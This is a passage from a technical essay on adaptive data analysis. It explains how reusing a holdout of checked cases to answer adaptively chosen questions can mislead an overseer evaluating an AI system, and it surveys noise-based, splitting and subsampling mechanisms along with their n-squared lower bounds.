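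Pr[sample = s | answer = y] ≤ 2^k · Pr[sample = s].

Suppose any question fixed in advance would mislead the overseer on at most a fraction p of samples. After she hears an answer, each misleading sample is at most 2^k times as probable as before, so the question she chooses next misleads her with probability at most 2^k·p. This is the same bound as for an answer of k bits, but it also holds for long answers that reveal little about the sample.

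An approximate version allows the inequality to fail with a small probability β, which is then added to the bound. Under this version, b bits of answers have a max-information of at most b + log₂(1/β). Twenty yes-or-no answers therefore count as 26.6 bits at β = 0.01, which is slightly worse than counting the bits directly.

Max-information has the advantage of composing across rounds. If each answer's max-information is bounded whatever the earlier answers were, the bounds add up over the session, and so do the failure probabilities. An overseer can therefore mix plain verdicts with noisy scores and keep a single running total. Further analysis of the answers doesn't increase the total unless she goes back to the cases.

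Mutual information is a more familiar measure than max-information, but it is too weak for this purpose because it averages over answers. A mechanism that usually reveals nothing but occasionally discloses the whole sample can have low mutual information. If a fixed question would mislead on one sample in a million, one bit of max-information raises the risk to at most two in a million. One bit of mutual information could raise it to about 2.5 percent, according to a formula from Dwork and colleagues.

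### Margins for twenty questions

Suppose the overseer has 10,000 checked cases and wants to ask 20 questions, with all 20 sample rates within the margin of the truth at once with probability 95 percent. If her questions must come from N possible ones, and n cases are used to answer each, the margin is

τ = √(ln(2N/0.05) / (2n)).

Her way of choosing questions determines N and n.

| How she chooses her questions | N | n | Margin (points) | What she may see before choosing the next question |
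|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fixed beforehand | 20 | 10,000 | 1.8 | Anything, including the files |
| As she goes, from a fixed menu of 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.0 | Anything, including the files |
| Freely, after yes-or-no answers | 2^20 − 1 | 10,000 | 3.0 | Only the yes-or-no answers |
| Freely, with 500 fresh cases per question | 20 | 500 | 8.2 | Anything about the cases already used |
| Freely, after exact scores | about 10,001^19 | 10,000 | 9.5 | Only the scores |

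All five margins assume that the cases are independent random draws from the population. With the menu, the bound covers all 100 questions at once, so the order she asks them in doesn't matter. With yes-or-no answers, 20 rounds can lead to at most 2^20 − 1 different questions, by the same count as before. Exact scores have 10,001 possible values, so there are 10,001^19 possible twentieth questions, and the possible questions from earlier rounds add almost nothing to that total. Splitting the files leaves only 20 questions to cover, because each question is fixed before anyone looks at the 500 cases used to answer it.

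If the overseer chooses her questions from a menu, the margin stays small even though she can read every file as she goes. A menu of a million questions gives a margin of only 3.0 points, the same as for free choice after yes-or-no answers. But she has to write the menu, or at least a rule that generates it, before she sees any of the cases.

The margin of 3.0 points holds only if the overseer sees nothing but yes-or-no answers until she has finished asking questions. For example, she may learn whether the program passed a check in at least 90 percent of the cases, but she must not learn how close it came to that threshold. She may look at all 20 exact scores at the end, provided she asks nothing further about these cases.

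Exact scores give the widest margin, wider than splitting the files, because each score reveals up to 13.3 bits. Most of that precision is useless to her, since the last digits describe only this sample. If her colleague rounds each score to a whole percentage, there are 101 possible answers and the margin falls to 6.8 points, plus up to half a point for the rounding, which is already better than splitting.

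The last margin also assumes that each case either passes or fails. If a question can give cases any score between 0 and 1, and the mechanism reports the average with unlimited precision, one answer can reveal the entire sample. For example, a question could assign each possible file its own decimal place, so that the digits of the average show which files are present. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2024) note in *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* that two questions are then enough to cause an error of any size.

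The 8.2 and the 9.5 mean different things. With 500 cases per question, the overseer certainly loses precision, since a rate near one half has a standard error of 2.2 points instead of the 0.5 points she would get from all 10,000. The 9.5 is a limit on the harm that the worst possible series of questions could do, and the real harm may be much smaller. If she used 19 of her 20 questions to test random rules and the last to test their majority vote, the vote's score would be only about 1.4 points too high on average, which is less than the margin for fixed questions. She may reasonably prefer the exact scores if she trusts herself not to exploit the sample, but the proof doesn't support that choice.

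### Few rounds and many

A series of 20 questions may include few follow-ups, or none. Liu and colleagues divide the questions into rounds, so that no question depends on the answer to another in the same round. A fixed list has one round, the majority vote has two, and a series in which every question depends on the one before has as many rounds as questions.

Once there are two rounds, adding more hardly changes the worst-case error. For k questions with suitably rounded sample averages as answers, Liu and colleagues cite a bound that grows as √(log k/n) for one round and as √(k/n) for two or more, and both are tight up to a constant factor. The second expression also appeared in the formula for the vote. But the number of rounds does affect what it takes to prevent the error.

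Data splitting is the simplest example of this. If the overseer has r rounds and knows where each begins, she needs a fresh part of the files only for each round, not for each question. The margin is then √r times the margin for a fixed list. For 20 questions on 10,000 cases, the margin with two rounds is 2.6 points, smaller than the 3.0 for yes-or-no answers, and she also gets exact scores. With three rounds the margin is 3.2 points, and with 20 it is back to 8.2. In the example of the vote, she could have asked about the 100 rules on 500 files and tested the vote on the other 500. The margin for all 101 questions would have been 9.1 points, compared with 19 from counting bits, and the vote would have scored about 50 percent.

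Experiments by Liu and colleagues show the same pattern. In a two-round analysis, they measured how strongly each of 400 attributes correlated with a label, then asked a single question based on all the results. In another analysis, they asked questions over 400 rounds, each depending on earlier answers. They compared data splitting with two methods that add noise to the answers. Splitting gave the lowest error for the two-round analysis, and adding Gaussian noise to every answer gave the lowest error for the 400-round one.

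Splitting by round requires the overseer to know when a new round begins, but Dwork and colleagues describe a method without this requirement. It answers from one part of the files until a comparison with a separate reserve set shows that an answer has gone wrong, then moves on to the next part. A harmless follow-up therefore doesn't use up a part. But the constants in the proof are so large that the method would require far too many cases for a hospital. With two rounds, a tolerance of 5 points and a 5 percent chance of error per answer, the reserve set alone would need about 5 million cases.

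Liu and colleagues built a tool called AdaptFun that can bound the number of rounds in advance if a computer program carries out the analysis. It reads the program's code and builds a graph of which results can affect later queries, including whether those queries run at all. It then estimates how often each step can repeat and finds the longest chain of dependent queries, which gives an upper bound on the number of rounds. The analyst can use this bound to choose a method before using the data.

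No such tool can detect a human reviewer's reasons for asking her next question. She can limit the number of rounds herself by writing down ten questions before seeing any of the answers, then using a new part of the files for the next ten. If an answer surprises her, she has to save her follow-up questions for the next batch.

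## Can added noise keep adaptively chosen questions reliable?

A reviewer who works in batches has to put off the question she most wants to ask. Her colleague can instead add a little random noise to every answer and let her ask whatever she likes next. The noise makes each answer less accurate, but it also obscures which way chance skewed the sample on each rule. The majority vote misled her only because the exact answers revealed that information.

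In the version with 1,000 random rules and 1,000 files, the vote seemed to be right 79 percent of the time but was really right 50 percent of the time. Suppose the colleague adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 points to each answer. Chance shifts a rule's score by only about 1.6 points, so which rules she reverses now depends mostly on the noise. Her vote then scores about 60 percent on the files. The error from reuse falls from 29 points to 10, but every answer now has about 5 points of noise.

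### How privacy limits overfitting

Differential privacy makes "a little noise" precise. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two samples S and S′ that differ in one case, and any set E of possible outputs,

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0, replacing one patient's file raises the probability of any output by at most about 5 percent of its value. δ is usually tiny and allows for rare exceptions. The definition comes from work on protecting people whose records are in a database. Dwork and colleagues showed that meeting it also protects the analyst from overfitting.

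A question can fit the sample better than the population only if it depends on who is in the sample, like the list of 200 copied admission numbers. If a private procedure chooses the question, replacing one patient in the sample with a new one barely changes how often the procedure would choose any given question. The replaced patient is then outside the sample and has no influence on the choice. The chosen question's expected score on a patient in the sample is therefore at most e^ε times its expected score on a patient outside it, plus δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0, the average gap is at most about 5 points. *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) credits this observation to the computer scientist Frank McSherry.

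Two properties make the definition suitable for follow-up questions. The first is composition. A series of private answers is still private, with a larger ε, even if each question depends on earlier answers. The values of ε at most add up, so 100 answers at ε = 0.01 are together private at ε = 1. A sharper theorem lowers this total to 0.54 if δ is allowed to rise by one in a million. The same theorem also gives 0.54 for 10,000 answers at ε = 0.001, where simple addition gives 10. For small ε, the total grows roughly as the square root of the number of answers.

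The other property is immunity to post-processing. Anything someone computes from private answers, without going back to the data, is as private as the answers. The reviewer's choice of her next question is such a computation, even though she does it in her head, so nobody has to predict her questions, list the allowed ones in advance or limit the number of rounds. The property requires that the private answers be her only source of information about the checked cases.

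### The transfer theorem

A bound on the average gap is not enough for a reviewer who wants all her answers to be right at once. For this she needs a transfer theorem, which says that answers that are both private and accurate on the sample are also accurate on the population. Dwork and colleagues proved the first one, and Jung and colleagues later found a simpler proof with better constants. Suppose that a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private and that, with probability at least 1 − β, all its answers are within α of the sample averages. Then for any positive c and d, all its answers are within

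α + (e^ε − 1) + c + 2d

of the population averages, with probability at least 1 − β/c − δ/d.

The proof compares both the answer and the population average with a third quantity, the posterior average. Once the session is over, the transcript makes some samples more probable than others. The posterior average of a question is its average over all possible samples, weighted by these new probabilities. An answer's distance from the population average is at most its distance from the posterior average plus the posterior average's distance from the population average.

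We can bound the distance between an answer and the posterior average by imagining that the colleague discards the files after the last answer and draws a replacement sample according to the new probabilities. The replacement and the transcript have the same joint distribution as the original sample and the transcript. So the answers must be as accurate on the replacement as they were on the original, even though the mechanism gave them before the replacement was drawn.

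Suppose some answer is more than α + c above its posterior average. Over replacement samples, it exceeds the sample average by more than α + c on average. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the part of this excess above α is at most 1, so it must be positive on more than a fraction c of the replacements. Each such transcript therefore comes with an inaccurate answer more than a fraction c of the time. Inaccurate answers have total probability at most β, so these transcripts have total probability at most β/c. The same reasoning covers answers that are too low.

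This half of the proof doesn't use privacy, and exact averages satisfy it with no error, because every sample that fits the transcript has the reported averages. Exact averages fail because the posterior average moves away from the population average, as it did when the vote scored 79 percent.

Privacy limits the drift. Suppose δ = 0, and consider one place in the sample, say the first file. Replacing the patient in that place changes the probability of the transcript by a factor of at most e^ε. By Bayes' rule, the transcript can then raise the probability that a particular patient is there by at most the same factor. A question's posterior average is therefore at most e^ε times its population average, and so exceeds it by at most e^ε − 1. The same argument applied to 1 minus the score shows that the posterior average can be too low by at most the same amount. If δ is positive, some transcripts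 can break this limit, but those that break it by more than 2d have a total probability of at most δ/d.

### About n² questions from n cases

The simplest private mechanism for averages, the Gaussian mechanism, adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each sample average. Replacing one of n files moves an average by at most 1/n. With 10,000 files and a σ of 1 percentage point, that shift is at most a hundredth of a standard deviation, so a single answer reveals almost nothing about whether a given patient is in the sample.

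Someone determined to find out could ask k questions that all depend on that patient and add up the answers. The total shift grows in proportion to k, but the total noise grows only in proportion to √k, so the combined evidence is √k/(nσ) standard deviations. In the example, it reaches one standard deviation after 10,000 questions. In general, it stays small while k is well below n²σ². For a fixed tolerance, the allowed number of questions therefore grows roughly as n², whereas with splitting the files or reusing exact averages it grows in proportion to n.

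For a tolerance of τ, the noise and the privacy loss must both stay below about τ, so the number of questions is proportional to n²τ⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the tolerance cuts the number of questions to about a sixteenth, compared with about a quarter under splitting.

Jung and colleagues give a formula with actual constants, so we can compare the methods. The table shows how many adaptive questions each method is guaranteed to handle if all answers must be within 10 points of the truth with probability 95 percent. The rounding column uses the description-length bound for exact averages rounded to whole percentages.

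| Checked cases | Splitting | Rounding | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 | 39 | 2 |
| 150,000 | 317 | 586 | about 325 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,789 | 3,911 | about 11,500 |

With 10,000 cases, the guarantee for Gaussian noise is too weak to use. It becomes stronger than the guarantee for splitting at about 150,000 cases and the one for rounding at about 300,000. For a tolerance of 5 points, it needs about 600,000 cases to become stronger than the guarantee for splitting. With a million cases, the best standard deviation for the noise (σ) is only about 0.8 points, but the tolerance also has to cover the privacy loss and the largest of 11,500 random errors.

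Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, regard this weakness at ordinary sample sizes as a major obstacle to practical use. They attribute it to constant factors lost in the proofs and to the requirement that the bounds hold even for an analyst who is trying to overfit. To see how much the proofs lose, they constructed a strategy designed to cause a large error, in which only the last question is adaptive. With 5,000 cases and up to 50,000 questions, the error it caused was within a factor of 2.5 of their bound for Gaussian noise. That factor is fairly small for an error, but the number of questions depends on the fourth power of the tolerance, so it could still mean almost forty times as many questions.

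### Thresholdout

The Gaussian mechanism adds noise to every answer, including answers the reviewer could have worked out from other data. Dwork and colleagues avoid this waste with Thresholdout, which they designed for reusing a holdout. The reviewer has a training set that she may study as closely as she likes, and her colleague keeps the holdout. He starts with a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. All his noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and falls off exponentially on both sides. He proceeds as follows:

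1. Before the first question, he adds noise of scale 2σ to T and keeps the result to himself.
2. When a question arrives, he first checks the budget. If it is used up, he refuses to answer.
3. Otherwise he computes the average score on the training set and on the holdout, and compares the gap between them with the noisy threshold plus fresh noise of scale 4σ.
4. If the gap is no larger, he reports the training average.
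5. If the gap is larger, he reports the holdout average plus noise of scale σ, lowers the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.

The paper's introduction describes the answer in the last step as a noisy training average, but the algorithm returns the holdout average, and only the holdout average would correct the reviewer's mistake. When the gap is small, she gets back a number she could have computed herself and learns only that the holdout average is close to it. The budget therefore falls only when the training set has misled her, or occasionally because of an unlucky draw of noise. For a fixed tolerance, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, and the number of corrections can grow almost as fast as the square of that size.

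The theorem's constants again make the required holdout set very large. Suppose she wants to ask 1,000 questions, with up to ten corrections and a tolerance of 10 points at 95 percent confidence. The theorem's conditions then require about 17 million holdout cases. SparseValidate, which reports no corrected figures, could handle the same number of questions with 10,000 cases.

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout with far less data than the theorem requires. They reran the simulation in which an ordinary holdout of 10,000 cases, used twice, had shown over 63 percent accuracy on pure noise. This time the analyst queried the holdout through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04, a noise setting of 0.01 and Gaussian noise in place of Laplace noise. The reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50 percent, though it could be off by up to 4 points when the training and holdout accuracies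 differed by no more than that. In pure noise, an attribute's correlations with the label on the training and holdout sets typically differ by only about 0.014. This is below the threshold, so for most attributes the analyst got her own training value back and learned little about the holdout.

A second experiment tested whether Thresholdout also hides real patterns. The researchers shifted the averages of 20 attributes by 0.06 in the direction of the label and left the rest as noise. With Thresholdout, the analyst still found a good classifier, and its accuracy on the holdout matched its accuracy on fresh data. The signal was so weak that even a perfect combination of the 20 attributes predicts the label correctly only about 61 percent of the time, which is lower than the accuracy an ordinary holdout had reported for pure noise.

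### Guessing first and checking afterwards

Rogers et al. developed Thresholdout into a method called Guess and Check, which gives valid margins without assuming that the analyst is trying to overfit. The colleague splits the checked cases into a guess set and a holdout. For each question, he applies any procedure he likes to the guess set to propose an estimate and a margin, such as "62 percent, give or take 6 points". He then computes the holdout average and the margin it can support at this stage of the session. If the difference between the two estimates, plus the holdout's margin, is no more than the proposed margin, he releases the guess unchanged. Otherwise, he reports the holdout average, rounded as coarsely as the proposed margin allows, and every later check becomes stricter.

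The strictness depends on how many different transcripts the session could have produced so far, as in the description-length argument. With 5,000 holdout cases and 95 percent confidence for the whole session, Hoeffding's inequality gives the holdout a margin of 2.2 points at the first question. If every guess passes, the margin grows to only 3.7 points by the hundredth question. If one guess fails at question 50, with a proposed margin of 10 points, the holdout's margin at question 100 is 4.8 points instead. The correction she gets at question 50 is also coarse, a multiple of about 6.5 points.

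When Rogers and colleagues paired this approach with good guessing procedures in their experiments, it improved on the worst-case bounds by orders of magnitude. It also beat splitting the data at modest sample sizes. Its success depends on the questioner. Someone who keeps overfitting the guess set will fail the checks, and eventually the holdout can't support the margins she asks for.

### Noise from random subsamples

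*Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) gives a method that needs no added noise. It answers each question from a new random subsample of the checked cases, and the answer must be one of a small number of values. To estimate an average, the colleague draws, say, 500 cases at random, records a yes or no for each, and reports the share of yeses. A case with a score of 0.7 is recorded as a yes with probability 0.7. The same case may be drawn again for later questions.

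Blanc proves that an answer based on w cases and with r possible values adds at most 4w(r − 1)/n to the mutual information between the transcript and the sample. With 10,000 checked cases, 500 single votes add less than a third of a bit in total, whereas one exact average can reveal 13.3 bits. Low mutual information alone limits only the average error, so Blanc uses a further argument to show that all the answers are accurate with high probability. The number of questions again grows roughly as n², but the theorem does not specify its constants, so it gives no figure to compare with those in the table.

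The method has two advantages for someone checking a system by hand. She can draw votes one at a time and stop once the result is clear, as long as the total number of votes stays within a limit. The error is also smaller for rare events. A setting that allows an error of 2.5 percentage points for something that happens half the time allows about 0.5 points for something that happens in 1 percent of cases.

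But she sees only votes. *Adaptive data analysis via subsampling*, a blog post on Blanc's paper, calls w(r − 1) the information cost of a question and points out that more precise answers allow fewer questions. This quantity is 1 for a vote from one case and 2,047 for a whole file of ten yes-or-no entries and an outcome. There are so many possible conversations with a chatbot that the bound places no useful limit on what she learns from reading one.

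### Known inputs and growing data

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient mechanism can answer many more than n² adaptive questions if it must work for arbitrary populations. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) shows that one can in a common situation. Suppose the hospital can draw as many realistic patient files as it likes, but knows the outcomes only for the checked cases. Huh's mechanism answers from an approximation of the population, which it corrects only when an answer disagrees too much with the checked cases. For a given tolerance, the number of corrections has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of questions, so a short record of the corrections determines everything the analyst sees. The number of checked cases therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of questions, though it also grows as 1/τ⁴.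 This situation is typical of AI oversight, where inputs are often plentiful and verified answers scarce.

All these results assume that the sample is complete before the first question. But a hospital learns new five-year outcomes every month, and a reviewer may decide to wait for more because the last answer was unclear. Marchant and Rubinstein (2024), in *Adaptive Data Analysis for Growing Data*, extend the resampling proof to this case. The analyst may choose both what to ask and when to ask it, based on the earlier answers and the number of cases so far. The proof compares each answer with the posterior average for the cases available when she asked, and the bound gets an extra factor that depends on how much the data have grown. If she asks her questions in batches and the final sample is a fixed multiple of the initial one, the amount of data required still grows as the square root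 of the number of questions. The margins can also narrow as cases accumulate.

The new cases must come from the same population as the old ones. The guarantee no longer applies if the hospital starts admitting different patients, or if each case includes the program's outputs and the developers update the program.

### What the overseer has to accept

Noise distorts answers about small groups the most. An error of 0.8 points for the whole population becomes 80 points for a group that makes up 1 percent of it, because the error is divided by the group's share. The reviewer could treat the group as its own population, but a million checked cases contain only about 10,000 patients from it. According to the table, that is enough for 39 questions with rounding and two with Gaussian noise.

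She also has to work within a budget, which she shares with any other reviewer whose answers from the same holdout reach her. When it runs out, she needs new cases.

The most difficult condition for many overseers is that they can't look at the holdout. People who check chatbots find faults by reading conversations, and under these methods a reviewer can freely read only those in the training set or guess set. If she notices there that the chatbot ignores a patient's age once the patient mentions pain, she can ask how often this happens in the holdout. Someone else then has to score each holdout conversation for this new fault, and can't tell her about anything else they notice.

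## How many questions is too many, and do ordinary questioners reach the limit?

A reviewer who has checked n cases and receives exact averages can be misled after fewer than n questions, as with the majority vote among random rules. Adding noise to the averages lets the number of questions she can safely ask grow roughly as n². If she fixes her questions beforehand, she can ask almost exponentially many, so it seemed possible that a better mechanism would allow far more than n² adaptive questions too.

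Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, were the first to prove that no efficient mechanism can accurately answer more than about n³ arbitrary adaptive questions, where n is the number of cases. A mechanism is efficient if its computing time per answer is at most polynomial in n, the size of a case and the length of the question. Steinke and Ullman (2015), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, lowered the limit to about n², which matches what adding noise achieves. They conclude that an efficient mechanism for arbitrary adaptive questions may as well be differentially private.

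Both proofs construct an analyst who works out which cases are in the sample from the answers alone, even though the mechanism may distort those answers in any way that keeps them accurate. The reviewer who copied out 200 admission numbers had the same information, but she got it by reading the files.

### Working out which cases are in the sample

The method comes from copy protection. A company that streams a television series can put a different pattern of watermarks in each subscriber's copy. If several subscribers mix their copies and publish the result, the company can trace the culprits by comparing the marks in the illegal copy with its records. Cryptographers call a set of patterns that makes this possible a fingerprinting code. In the proof, the subscribers are the cases in the population, the culprits are the n cases in the sample, and the illegal copy is the mechanism's series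 of answers.

Steinke and Ullman use a population of 2,000n cases. Suppose for now that the mechanism sees how a question applies to its own cases and nothing else. The analyst then repeats these steps:

1. She picks a rate p at random, marks each case in the population "yes" with probability p and "no" otherwise, and asks how common "yes" is.
2. The mechanism doesn't know p. It has to give a high answer if nearly every case is a yes and a low one if hardly any are, and it can only find out which from its own cases.
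3. She rounds the answer to yes or no and updates a score for every case in the population. A case gains points if its mark agrees with the answer and loses points if it doesn't, and rare marks count for more.
4. When a case's score passes a threshold, she concludes that it is in the sample and gives it the value zero in all later questions.

The limit of n² comes from comparing how fast two kinds of score grow. The mechanism has no access to the mark of a case outside its sample, so that case's score is a random walk, typically about √k away from zero after k questions. The answers do depend on the marks of the sampled cases, and Steinke and Ullman prove that the combined score of these n cases grows in proportion to k. The average score of a sampled case is therefore proportional to k/n, which is much larger than √k once k is much larger than n².

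Suppose the sample has 100 cases and each question adds half a point to the cases' combined score. After a million questions, the cases in the sample average 5,000 points, while a case outside it typically scores within about 1,000 of zero.

As the analyst identifies cases and removes them from her questions, the mechanism has fewer left to base its answers on, until it has none and can only guess. Hardt and Ullman used an older kind of code that identifies only one case for every n² or so questions, so they needed about n³ questions to find all n cases. With Steinke and Ullman's interactive code, the analyst removes cases as she goes and finds the whole sample with a number of questions proportional to n². This works even if only slightly more than half of the mechanism's answers are accurate.

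### Hiding the rest of the question

A real mechanism receives the whole question, including how it applies to cases outside the sample. In the attack above, it could count how many of the 2,000n cases the analyst has marked "yes". Both proofs use encryption to prevent this.

Each case in the population consists of a number i and a secret key for that number. The analyst encrypts the mark for case i with key i and puts all 2,000n encrypted marks into the question. To apply the question to a case, the mechanism looks up the encrypted mark with the same number and decrypts it with the case's key. The mechanism holds n cases and therefore n keys. An efficient mechanism can't decrypt the other marks, so it can read only the marks for its own cases, as the fingerprinting attack requires.

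The result depends on these assumptions:

- The mechanism is efficient.
- One-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most cryptographers believe this, but nobody has proved it.
- The analyst knows the true population, including every key. The only thing she doesn't know is which cases the mechanism received.
- The number of possible cases is larger than any polynomial in n. Otherwise the keys would be so short that the mechanism could try them all.
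- The mechanism has to work for every population and every efficient analyst.

The limit depends on the assumption about the number of possible cases. If the hospital has far more checked cases than there are possible files, exact averages are accurate for every question at once, as they were for questions about age band and survival. Long records and conversations don't have this protection. Hardt and Ullman give the example of genetic studies, which often have hundreds of patients and data on millions of positions in the genome.

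Between these extremes, the obstacle is computing time. If each case consists of d bits, known mechanisms can answer a number of adaptive questions exponential in roughly n/√d, but their running time is exponential in d. Once d is on the order of n², this number is no longer large. Steinke and Ullman prove, without any cryptographic assumption, that for d this large even a mechanism with unlimited computing power fails after a number of questions proportional to n².

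The attack also fails if the mechanism can draw unlimited unlabelled cases, because it would then collect all the keys. This is why Huh's mechanism, which relies on a large supply of realistic patient files, can answer more than n² questions.

The theorem describes how the limit grows but is of little use as a practical threshold. With the parameters that Steinke and Ullman state, the attack takes at least 4 million times n² questions, where n is the number of cases, or 400 trillion questions for 10,000 cases. For the same number of cases, the methods in the previous section's table guarantee accuracy to within 10 points for at most 39 questions. The theory leaves the range between these figures open, but for a simple mechanism such as exact averages, the danger starts much nearer 39.

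### Mechanisms that use no randomness

All the general methods for reaching n² use random noise or random subsamples. A colleague may prefer a rule that always gives the same answers to the same series of questions, such as rounding each average to a whole percentage. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, asked whether any such deterministic rule can do as well as noise. They found that the answer depends on the analyst's computing power.

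If that power is unlimited, she can make any deterministic mechanism give an answer that is wrong by more than 10 points within about n log n questions. She searches by elimination. Suppose the population is 20,000 patients, the sample is 1,000, and the mechanism again has access only to how a question applies to the cases in its sample. She starts with a list of every possible sample. Since the mechanism uses no randomness, she can work out what it would answer for each one.

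The analyst numbers the patients and considers the question "is this patient's number at most j?" for every j from 0 to 20,000. The true answer rises from 0 to 100 percent as j increases, so an accurate mechanism must start with a low answer and end with a high one, whichever sample it holds. But when j increases by one, the answer can change only for samples that contain the patient with the new number, a small minority of the list of possible samples. The answers therefore can't all jump from low to high at the same j, and at some j many samples would produce an answer below 50 percent and many others an answer above it. She asks that question, and the reply rules out a large share of the list.

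Later in the session, some patients appear in most of the remaining samples, so a step past one of them could change most of the answers. Cohen and colleagues therefore count any patient in at least 80 percent of the remaining samples as a yes in every question. There are at most 1,250 such patients. With this change, the analyst can always find a question for which every accurate answer eliminates at least a tenth of the list.

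The list starts with 20,000 to the power 1,000 entries, a number with 4,302 digits, and shrinks to a single sample after about 94,000 questions. Every patient in that sample is now a permanent yes. The mechanism's data are therefore the same whether the answer is yes for 5 percent of the population or for all of it, so it can't answer both versions of the question correctly.

Extending this to mechanisms that read the whole question was harder. The analyst can't rely on encryption, because a mechanism could use the encrypted text as a source of randomness, so the analyst instead hides the relevant values among an enormous number of random ones. Changing one patient's relevant value then has almost no effect on what the mechanism would answer for samples without that patient. This argument replaces more limited results from July 2026 in the revised version of the paper. Cohen and colleagues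 disclose that they obtained the argument using ChatGPT, then edited and verified it.

They also show that a little randomness doesn't help much. A mechanism with b random bits fails within a number of questions proportional to n log n + b, so it needs about n² random bits to last for about n² questions.

If the analyst has limited computing power, however, a deterministic mechanism can answer about n² questions, ignoring logarithmic factors, if pseudorandom generators exist. The mechanism gets random bits from half of the checked cases. Because the cases are in random order, it can divide them into blocks, compare the first half of each block with the second, and record which comes first alphabetically. This gives it about √n random bits, which it stretches into a long pseudorandom string. It uses this string in place of random noise when it answers questions from the other half of the cases.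 An efficient analyst who could defeat this mechanism but not the version with real noise could be used to tell pseudorandom strings from random ones, which by assumption no efficient test can do.

A human reviewer clearly has limited computing power. Neither she nor any computer she might use can simulate a mechanism on a list of samples whose length is a 4,302-digit number. Her colleague can therefore generate his noise with an ordinary cryptographic program, as long as she doesn't know the starting values. But the positive result is for a mechanism that imitates noise, so it doesn't cover exact averages, even though they are also deterministic.

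### Would anyone ask questions like these?

One objection is that no real reviewer resembles these analysts. In Steinke and Ullman's proof, the analyst chose the population herself and hid secret keys in it. She already knows everything about it, so she has no reason to ask, and her questions are blocks of encrypted text. Limits derived from such an analyst may have little bearing on a reviewer who wants to know how the program treats old men.

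Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, removed one of these advantages by dividing the analyst's role between one party who chooses the population and another who asks the questions without knowing the secrets in it. The questioner can still hide her questions if the cases contain keys for identity-based encryption, which lets anyone with a single public key encrypt a message to a named recipient. She first learns the public key through ordinary questions, then encrypts each mark to the case it belongs to. The limit is again about n², so it doesn't depend on the questioner's private knowledge of the population. But the population is still artificial, and she is still trying to make the mechanism fail.

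Feedback can break a guarantee even when nobody intends harm, as Woodruff and Zhou (2026) point out in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*. They study algorithms that keep short summaries of large data streams. One of their examples is an optimisation procedure that calls the same subroutine at every step, with later inputs that depend on the subroutine's earlier random choices. The majority vote is a similar case in data analysis, because combining many weak predictors is a respectable method that a reviewer could use in good faith.

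Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, take the objection more seriously and try to describe a typical questioner. They treat her knowledge as a state that changes with each answer and determines her next question, and they limit how it can change. As the limits loosen, their bounds move from those for questions fixed beforehand to those for a fully adaptive analyst. For example, a reviewer whose next question depends only on her last few answers can't combine 1,000 answers into a majority vote. Zrnic and Hardt use the same approach to explain why gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks, tends to overfit less than its adaptive nature would suggest. Nobody has measured these limits for an overseer, and if she keeps notes, she may be able to use answers from much further back than the model allows.

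Another approach is to restrict the questions. *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) studies data whose cases are not independent of each other, such as hospital files that include many members of the same families. It allows only concentrated queries, which are questions whose average on a freshly drawn data set would almost certainly be close to the truth. If the analyst fixes these questions beforehand, exact averages answer them correctly.

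They are not harmless if she chooses them adaptively. When the questions are about as concentrated as they would be for n independent cases, any mechanism that adds independent noise to the sample average fails after roughly n questions, however much noise it adds. Rapoport and colleagues also prove that such a mechanism can handle nearly that many. In the data set they use to prove the failure, about √n distinct cases each appear about √n times. The limit of n is the square of the number of distinct cases, so the result fits the earlier rule if repeated cases count only once. An overseer with 10,000 test conversations generated from 100 templates should therefore be careful about treating them as 10,000 cases.

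### What reuse has done to real benchmarks

Machine learning developers have reused the same public test sets for years, which serves as an informal experiment on this question. In 2018 and 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two heavily used collections of labelled photographs, following the original collection process as closely as they could. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), accuracy on the new photographs was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 lower for ImageNet, largely because the new photographs were of a different kind.

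The ranking of the models supports this explanation. If developers had been exploiting chance features of the old test set, much of the apparent progress from one model to the next should have disappeared on new photographs. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) reports that relative progress largely survived. It also cites a 2019 analysis by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues of over one hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where participants submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. That analysis found little evidence of severe overfitting from ordinary use of the leaderboards.

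Both studies predate today's language models, and their subjects were mostly people responding to a single score. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt had suggested in 2015 why this might be fairly safe. Their Ladder mechanism updates a leaderboard only when a submission clearly beats the best so far, so it needs about as many cases as it would if the submissions had been fixed beforehand. Developers who ignore small differences in score behave as if they were using the Ladder mechanism.

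In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested a related explanation with AI agents as the questioners. They suspected that successful strategies can be described briefly, so that little information about the validation cases ends up in the final model, however many scores the developer has seen. An agent based on Claude Opus developed models for eight data sets, receiving validation scores as it worked. Another agent then compressed its strategy into a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or parts of words). A fresh agent had to reproduce the result using only this prompt and the training data.

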